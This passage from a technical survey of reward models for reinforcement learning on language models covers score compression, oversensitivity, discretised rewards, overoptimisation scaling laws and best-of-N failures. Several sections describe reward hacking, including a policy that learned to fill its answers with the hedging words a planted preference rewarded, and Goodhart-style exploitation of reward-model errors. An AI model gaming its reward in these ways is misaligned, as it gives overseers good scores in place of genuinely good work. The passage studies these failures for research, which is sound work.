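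Closely bunched scores can also lead to reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, attributes this to "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly the same score to similar images made from one prompt, and GRPO turns these tiny gaps into large advantages when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then pushes the image generator toward whatever feature happened to cause the gap.

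Without the division, the size of the score differences affects learning again. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 then produce advantages ten times as large as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 do, whereas GRPO would give the two groups almost identical advantages. In a direct comparison, the fixed factor led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. Because that reward was also the one used in training, the result is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' separate tests.

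A fixed factor is needed partly because of the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle movements, uses rewards between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such rewards can't exceed 0.5, so GRPO's division by it at least doubles the advantages. Developers choose β, the weight on the KL penalty, to suit these larger advantages. If they remove the division without lowering β, the penalty can outweigh the reward and slow learning. *Plan-R1* therefore replaces the standard deviation with a constant. In its driving tasks, the groups that included unsafe plans had the most widely spread rewards, so GRPO's division had given them the least weight even though they mattered most for safety.

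*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) raises the variance of the reward scores within each group of answers while keeping their mean and order. Standard GRPO normalizes the scores in each group, so widening every gap by the same factor would have no effect. With that method, any benefit has to come from changing the relative sizes of the gaps. The adjustment uses only the original scores, so it adds no information about which gaps reflect a real difference in quality.

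## Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models can also give different scores to equally good answers, which is the opposite error from compression. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, an open reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, which is slightly higher than Farah's score.

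Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers implies odds of about 66 million to one in favour of Djokovic. The prestige of singles over doubles can't fully explain the gap, because Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together but scored −1.7 and −8.2.

Such gaps can make training favor some correct answers over others. Suppose a policy answers the prompt four times, naming Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh and Juan Sebastián Cabal, who was Farah's partner and scored −15.4. All four answers are correct, but GRPO would give them advantages of 0.93, 0.86, −0.27 and −1.52. Training would make the last two less likely, reducing the variety of the policy's answers without making them more accurate.

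### Two measures instead of one

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Both use a tolerance ε, and gaps no larger than ε count as ties.

Discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

Specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. The Wimbledon example has six correct answers and two wrong ones, which form 12 pairs of unequal quality and 16 of equal quality. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. ArmoRM's scores for the same answers range only from 0.031 to 0.084. With a tolerance of 0.008, it has a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7%.

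Accuracy combines the two measures if it covers every kind of pair. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* counts a pair as correct when the scores and the true qualities have the same order, which for equally good answers means equal scores. With ε = 0,

accuracy = discriminative ability × share of unequal pairs + specificity × share of equal pairs.

Skywork V1 orders 11 of the 12 unequal Wimbledon pairs correctly. Its scores are precise decimals that almost never tie, so its specificity at zero tolerance is about zero, and its accuracy over all 28 pairs is 11/28, or 39%. Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one answer is better, and by that measure its accuracy would be 11/12, or 92%.

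The Ties area of RewardBench 2 is an exception. It has 102 handwritten prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with one or more correct answers and several wrong ones. Sixty per cent of the score is for ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. The other 40% is for keeping the spread among the correct answers smaller than the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Malik and colleagues wanted training to push a model more strongly towards correct answers than towards a narrower range of them. But the second part makes up only about 7% of the benchmark's final score. It also permits large gaps between correct answers if the wrong ones score far enough below them, and policy-gradient methods still respond to those gaps.

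### A perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

The theoretical argument starts from a simple model of the scores for one prompt:

r(y) = s × quality(y) + d + noise(y).

Quality is a whole number, s is the number of points that each level of quality adds, and d is a constant. The noise stands for whatever else about the text affects the score, such as a famous name. It is equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2, but the same answer always gets the same value.

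If s = 10, with wrong answers at level 0 and right ones at level 1, wrong answers score between −5 and 5 and right answers between 5 and 15. Every right answer outscores every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect. But the scores of two right answers differ by 3.3 points on average, and can differ by almost 10.

Raising the tolerance makes more of these gaps count as ties, but it also makes some real differences count as ties. If ε is a fraction of s, the difference between two noise terms has a triangular distribution, which gives

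discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 (for neighbouring levels)

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

average of the two = 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4.

| Tolerance, as a fraction of s | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 99% | 79% |

With the raw scores, the average peaks at 5/6, when the tolerance ε is 2/3. Discretisation, which replaces the scores with a few whole numbers, can reach 100% on both measures. In the example, giving 1 to every answer above 5 points and 0 to every answer below is enough.

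### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that a good threshold exists, but finding it requires knowing where one level of quality ends and the next begins.

Quality may not come in levels. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers, but that limit doesn't necessarily sort answers into levels. A reader may see no difference between a first draft and a second, or between the second and a third, and still prefer the third to the first.

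The assumption also conflicts with calibration. In the coat example from the first section, 60% of people preferred the answer that explained its arithmetic, so a calibrated reward model scores it 0.405 higher. Viswanathan and colleagues hold that people's average preference between equally useful answers should usually be even, and that any imbalance comes from personal context, differing interpretations or bias. On that view, the two answers should get the same score. No reward model can be both calibrated and specific on that pair, so a developer has to decide whether the 60-40 split reflects a difference in quality.

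The linear formula assumes that every step in quality is worth the same number of points. This doesn't hold if a reward model compresses the top of its range. Noise too small to hide the difference between bad and mediocre answers could then hide the difference between good and excellent ones.

The bound on the noise is the least realistic premise, because it guarantees a perfect ranking. Skywork V1's scores on the Wimbledon prompt violate it. Farah scores below Sock, so no threshold can separate the winners from the wrong answers.

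Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also analyse bell-shaped noise, which has no bound. Suppose its standard deviation is half the distance between the two levels. Raw scores order 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% incorrectly. With a threshold halfway between the levels, 71% are ordered correctly, 27% tie and under 3% are reversed, while specificity is 73%. The average of specificity and the share of unequal pairs ordered correctly is 72%, compared with at most 68% for the raw scores. They prove that the halfway threshold always gives a higher average, but the advantage can be as small as about one percentage point, and it disappears as the noise approaches zero. The average weights the two measures equally, which a developer who cares mainly about correctness might not want.

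### Grouping scores during training

Since nobody knows the true levels, their method estimates which scores are too close to distinguish. It works on any neural reward model without retraining it:

1. The program scores each of the policy's answers to a prompt, and makes four further passes with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The spread of the four scores gives a standard deviation for that answer.
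2. For each pair of answers, the program treats the scores as independent bell curves and computes the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and S is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations, this probability is Φ((Δ − gap)/S) − Φ((−Δ − gap)/S).
3. The program merges answers into groups, but only as long as every pair in a group has a probability above a cut-off p*.
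4. It ranks the groups by average score and gives every answer its group's rank, a whole number, as the reward.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. Suppose a policy gives seven of the Wimbledon answers: the five winners named above and two wrong answers, Sock and Martina Hingis (who scored −21.9). If every standard deviation is 2 (an invented figure), any two answers up to about 7.6 points apart pass the cut-off. The program forms two groups, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper one and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis in the lower one.

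Grouping the scores removes the large gap between Strýcová and Hsieh, as well as Sock's lead over Farah, but it also gives Cabal and Farah the same reward as the two wrong answers. The raw scores ordered nine of the ten unequal pairs correctly and tied none of the 11 equal pairs. The grouped scores order six of the unequal pairs correctly and tie the other four, and they tie five of the equal pairs.

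The method needs no training, but the researchers had to tune Δ and p* for each reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts with labelled groups of answers. Reward models are usually trained without dropout, so the spread of the four scores is only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Using three, eight or 12 passes instead of four made almost no difference. The researchers did not compare their method with grouping scores within a fixed distance, so it is unclear how much the dropout contributes. The method made GRPO training take about 15% longer.

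### Results on questions with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the Ties prompts. They put each prompt's scores on a common scale and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread, because the raw scores performed best at that setting in most cases. The table shows each figure before and after grouping. "All correct above all wrong" is the benchmark's own accuracy measure.

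| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | All correct above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

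Skywork V1's raw scores separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but they differ by more than the tolerance in more than half of the pairs of equally good answers. However, the measurement treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so a reward model would lose specificity for scoring "pink" above "Tuesday" as a colour of the rainbow, even though many people would consider one answer better than the other.

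For every model, grouping raised the average of the two new measures but lowered the benchmark's overall Ties score, which fell from 80.2% to 69.8% for Skywork V1. The benchmark's accuracy falls so sharply because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt. Such a tie does limited harm in reinforcement learning, since it favours neither answer, but in best-of-N it can mean choosing between the two at random.

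Simpler methods did worse. Splitting Skywork V1's scores at the median raised specificity to 60.4% but cut discriminative ability to 67.6%. Averaging the four dropout scores, without grouping, left both measures almost unchanged.

The size of the gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain. In the test that varied the number of passes, the default of four gave a discriminative ability of 98.2% and a specificity of 43.6%. That specificity is only about one point higher than that of the raw scores, and the paper doesn't explain why it differs from the 52.5% in the main results.

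### A planted preference for hedging

The next experiment tested whether grouping stops a policy from exploiting an irrelevant preference. The researchers trained reward models on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

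With the 20% mixture, a policy trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. When asked a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of, it answered "most likely a Casino" at step 32, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to sentence after sentence. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less, kept its ability to follow instructions, and gave the same plain answer to the riddle at steps 64 and 112. With the 10% mixture, training on raw scores did less damage. Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% one.

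This is good evidence that small, consistent preferences can dominate training and that grouping can limit their effect. But the researchers planted a preference that fits their theory, since it is easy to learn and weaker than the preference for correct answers. When an irrelevant feature changes the score more than correctness does, as a player's name seems to in the Wimbledon example, grouping would preserve much of that feature's effect.

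### Training with real reward models

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 60,000 prompts, half from real chatbot conversations and half from sets of mathematics problems and precise instructions. The reward came only from a reward model, with no correctness checks. They ran each combination of four reward models and two values of β three times, then tested the policies on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). They report that grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none significantly worse.

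These are the results on MATH, where the policy scored 47.2% before training:

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Grouped, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Grouped, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

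The claim of no regressions depends on the error ranges. With Skywork V2 and the larger β, grouping lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the range of ±28.3 is too wide for the drop to count as significant. The researchers explain that one run failed because the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. The figures fit two runs near 50% and one near 1%.

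With three runs, this test can't detect such a failure. If two runs match the baseline and the third falls short, the average drops by a third of the shortfall, while the standard deviation rises to 0.58 times the shortfall. The drop therefore stays within one standard deviation however badly the third run fails. Failures also occurred with raw scores, as ArmoRM's wide ranges suggest, so grouping didn't introduce the problem. But there is too little evidence to rule out regressions, and with Skywork V2 the grouped average was lower at both values of β.

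Grouping helped most where training on raw scores had made the policy worse at mathematics. With GRM and the smaller β, the result fell from 47.2% to 39.5% with raw scores but only to 45.9% with grouped ones. Raising β to 0.05 helped more than grouping did, giving 48.5% with raw scores and 49.0% with grouped ones. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by limiting damage, which a stronger KL penalty can also do. Part of its effect may come from the policy learning less, since the reward produces no update when all eight answers in a set fall into one group. All of these results come from one policy and one training algorithm.

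### Where the variance comes from

The previous section described evidence that a policy learns slowly when reward variance is low. Viswanathan and colleagues object that the source of the variance matters more than its amount: it helps when it comes from differences in quality and harms when it comes from differences between equally good answers. For any one prompt, the two kinds add up:

reward variance = variance between quality levels + variance within quality levels.

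If the policy gives the seven Wimbledon answers equally often, the variance of Skywork V1's rewards is 63. The difference between right and wrong answers accounts for 40% of that variance, and the other 60% comes from differences among answers of equal quality.

The useful share of the variance also shrinks as the policy improves. In the simple noise model, a policy that is right with probability p has a variance of s²p(1 − p) between levels and s²/12 within them. The variance between levels makes up 75% of the total when the policy is right half the time, 36% at 95%, and 11% at 99%. A policy that is almost always right therefore learns mostly from irrelevant differences.

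Razin and colleagues can accept much of this, since they don't claim that high variance is enough without accuracy. But their experiments could not reveal oversensitivity, because they used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. They treated every difference in ArmoRM's decimal scores as a real difference in quality, although its specificity on the Ties prompts is only 35.4%. Neither group tested the objection directly by comparing reward models with the same total variance but different shares of it due to real differences in quality.

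Random variation in rewards can help training even when it carries no information about quality. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added small random amounts to the rewards that a program gave for correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH was 39% before training, 48.0% after ordinary GRPO and 52.6% after GRPO with the noise. Across several models, 1,000 training steps with noise matched or beat 9,000 steps without it. The noise was new each time and unrelated to the text, so on average it favoured no answer. Skywork V1, by contrast, scores Djokovic above Farah every time, and a policy can learn that preference. When Wei and colleagues added noise to a reward model's decimal scores instead, they saw no discernible effect.

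Their results also suggest a drawback of grouping. With right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient nearly vanished whenever most answers in a batch got the same reward, and learning stalled. Whole-number ranks can cause the same problem, particularly if Δ is so large that better and worse answers end up in one group. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretisation may slow learning and so lower the best performance a policy reaches.

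## Telling the best answers from good ones

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both move the policy's output towards the highest-scoring answers, so errors among those answers do more harm than errors elsewhere. A reward model lacks tail calibration when true quality stops rising with the score at the top of the range. Such a model can still have high ranking accuracy, because the top-scoring answers make up a small part of any ordinary test.

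### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each one. They could then use the gold model to score anything the policy wrote.

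The smaller model's score kept rising during optimisation. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The decline is therefore slow in terms of N. If the peak came at N = 1,000, best-of-N would be no better than a single answer only once N reached about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

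Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested how well it predicted results up to N = 60,000. The value of b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

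In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation when the methods differ. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would have, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

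Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the score is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given score, the average true quality is then

mean quality + (score − mean score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If half of the variance in the score is error, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline in quality comes from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because this was true at every length in its training data.

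The gold model is also the main limitation. It is a reward model of the same family as those being tested, and the design leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a given amount of data allows a policy to go. Their argument is about the scarcity of top answers. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and in their simplified model it carries no information about any others. The policy can then do no better than pick the best answer the data cover. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gain is at most

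s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data's limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data buys 37% more. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on except the reward model's errors.

Their experiments covered that same range of M, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for M itself. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

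### Why errors at the top weigh most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the importance of scoring the top answers correctly from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is largely a choice of units, since measuring quality by an answer's rank among the others gives an even spread if there are no ties. They also assume that the reward model only reorders the answers, meaning that each score depends only on true quality and the scores, too, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

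Write g(u) for the true quality of the answers that score u. The best policy then has

average quality = ∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

In these units, average quality is also the policy's win rate against the starting policy. The KL divergence depends only on how the scores are spread, so it is the same for every g. Errors therefore change the policy's average quality but not its KL divergence. The factor e^(u/β) determines how much each error affects that average. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

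Take two reward models that each rank 75% of pairs correctly. One reverses the order of the answers in the bottom half and gets everything else right. The other does the same to the top half. The formula gives these win rates:

| β | KL divergence | Perfect ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 65.7% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
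| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% |

The first model soon becomes as good as a perfect one. With the second, the win rate peaks at about 63% and then declines towards 50%, the pattern Gao and colleagues observed. No benchmark that counts correctly ordered pairs would distinguish the two models.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many of the best answers a reward model needs to rank correctly. If it orders the best 40% correctly, the result is close to optimal even with the worst possible errors below. Ordering only the best 10% is enough at moderate divergence, but not at higher β. With the bottom 90% in reverse order, the win rate is 97% at β = 0.02, one point below the optimum, but 64% at β = 0.1 and 45% at β = 0.5, which is worse than no training. A policy that rarely writes excellent answers has to pass through the middle of the range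 first, so errors there can stop it from ever reaching the top. This fits Shang and colleagues' point that whether a misranking is harmless depends on the policy's current average.

The second assumption is more restrictive. If the score depends only on true quality, two equally good answers always get the same score, which rules out both random error and the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues measured. Real scores are also unevenly spread. A reward model gives its highest-scoring answers less weight than the formula implies if it compresses the top of its range, and more if it stretches the top.

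### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

Improving a reward model's judgment of the best answers requires examples of such answers, and the policy seldom produces any. A stronger model can supply them, but a conventional reward model may then learn that model's style instead of what makes its answers good. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 on-policy ones, and the resulting reward model guided the policy no better.

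They used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Because the criteria concern content, a stronger model's phrasing should affect the score less. But two very good answers often meet the same criteria and tie.

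Their procedure refines the rubric where it ties or nearly ties:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The program scores a pool of answers from other models and takes the top two.
3. GPT-4.1 compares these two answers, works out what distinguishes them, and adds or changes criteria accordingly.
4. The program scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the cycle repeats.

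In one medical example, two strong answers had tied. The refined rubric included a criterion for mentioning that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics and compared the result with Qwen3-8B, the finished model from the same family. They took "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last row, they used 16 answers per prompt from a wider range of strong models. The final two columns show the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences, first on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B and then on pairs from the weaker base model.

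| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs, varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

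The cleanest test compares the rows for one good pair and one great pair, because both use the same number of refinements. The great pair raised accuracy more on the stronger answers and less on the weaker ones, and it produced the better policy in all three domains, which fits the theorem. The last two rows fit it less well, since using varied models slightly lowered accuracy on the stronger answers but still improved the policy. The accuracy figures count ties as mistakes, which is why some are below 50%, so part of the improvement in accuracy may come from longer rubrics producing fewer ties.

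GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the finished policies. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, following Gao and colleagues, so that the judge's preferences would match the training signal. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which others may not share. Two benchmarks with rubrics written by experts provide a partial outside check. From the first rubrics to the last, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on the finance part of PRBench. These gains are smaller than those in win rate but in the same direction. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined on both the win rate and the benchmarks. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

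### Best-of-N and the top percentile

For best-of-N, the effect of the top of the score range can be worked out without assuming anything about how scores relate to quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem in terms of within-prompt quantiles, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of reward models on that framing.

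If no two answers tie, the quantiles of the policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest quantile of the N. That quantile is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N, so its density is the derivative, N × u^(N−1). Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at quantile u. The average quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is then

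V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

The formula contains quantiles but no scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result at any N. Calibration, in the sense of matching preference probabilities, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient here. The result depends on the curve Q and, as N grows, only on its right-hand end.

A reward model can order about 98% of answer pairs correctly even if the 1% of answers it scores highest are worthless. This happens, for example, if an answer's true quality equals its reward-score quantile u in the bottom 99% and is zero in the top 1%.

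| N | Share of returned answers from the top 1% | Average quality | Average quality with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The second column is 1 − 0.99^N. Quality peaks at 0.81 when N is 9 or 10, and by N = 64 it has fallen almost to its starting value. If the fault affected only the top 0.01% of answers, the same decline would take about a hundred times as many answers. In general, a fault in the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

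Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, more answers never hurt. If Q rises and then falls, V(N) has a single peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where an extra answer doesn't help. In general, V(N) can have more than one turning point, contrary to a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one whatever true quality looks like. Suppose the bottom 50% of answers are wrong, the next 49% right, the next 0.99% wrong and the top 0.01% right. Best-of-N is then right 49% of the time at N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000. This curve has two turning points, and a developer who tested only up to N = 5 would see only improvement.

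### Which errors take over

How often the reward model makes very large errors determines whether Q falls at the top. Suppose right answers have a true quality of 1 and wrong ones 0, half of the answers are right, and the score is quality plus an independent error. An answer that scores 5 is either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. The odds that it is right are the probability density of the first error divided by that of the second. The table compares three error distributions. The normal (Gaussian) distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has a scale of 1, and its density falls by a constant factor for each extra point of error. The Student's t distribution has three degrees of freedom and heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than in the other two.

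| Score | Chance of being right, Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a very high score is almost proof of a right answer. With Laplace errors, an error of 4 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 5, and that ratio stays the same however high the score. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 50 is nearly as likely as an error of 49, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the answer. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded measure of quality. As N grows, best-of-N keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the quality of a random answer with heavy-tailed errors.

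Whether quality eventually declines as N grows depends on the kind of error the reward model makes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a more accurate model only postpones the decline. In simulations with very heavy tails, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at N = 32 when it was 0.95.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier shown how heavy-tailed scores affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t², and training raises this to 1/t. The average score goes up by about one point, because the policy scores at least t once in every t answers. The KL divergence is roughly (ln t)/t, which is about 0.006 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. A policy can thus gain any number of points with almost no KL divergence,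 whatever the penalty weight β. It is still no more useful than the starting policy, because it behaves the same way nearly all the time. With Gaussian scores, answers above t = 1,000 would be so rare under the starting policy that the same one-point gain would require a divergence of about 500.

The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely in ordinary training. They also prove that loosening the penalty leads to better answers if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. A bounded reward, such as the quantile that Balashankar and colleagues used, rules out this particular failure.

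They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, a smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this string that a model using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 from Llama, and its average score would rise by only 0.02. The evidence favours light tails, although it comes from two models and concerns the scores, not the errors.

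Light tails are not enough if the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let both groups have normally distributed scores, with the right answers higher on average and the wrong ones more spread out. For small N the averages decide the contest, and for large N the spreads do. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

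N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

A small change in ranking accuracy, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, can accompany a large change in where the crossover comes. Suppose that right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, ranking accuracy is 74% and the crossover comes at about N = 270,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, ranking accuracy drops only to 71%, but the crossover comes at about N = 7.

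Yano and colleagues propose estimating this crossover without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with higher scores contains the right answers. This assumption fails exactly when a reward model scores wrong answers higher on average. More generally, the distribution of scores alone cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are good, because taking logarithms can turn heavy-tailed scores into light-tailed ones without changing which answer best-of-N returns. Finding out requires checking some of those answers.

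### How common the failure is

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using Frick and colleagues' PPE data, which contain 32 answers to each prompt and record which are correct. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they computed the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32. A negative tail excess means that the top four are correct less often than answers picked at random.

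Six of the 65 pairs had a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. Only one clearly showed the classic rise and fall. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. In four others, correctness was highest at N = 1, so using the reward model at all made results worse. The loss at N = 32 was 16.5 points with Starling-7B and 17.1 with one of the InternLM2 models.

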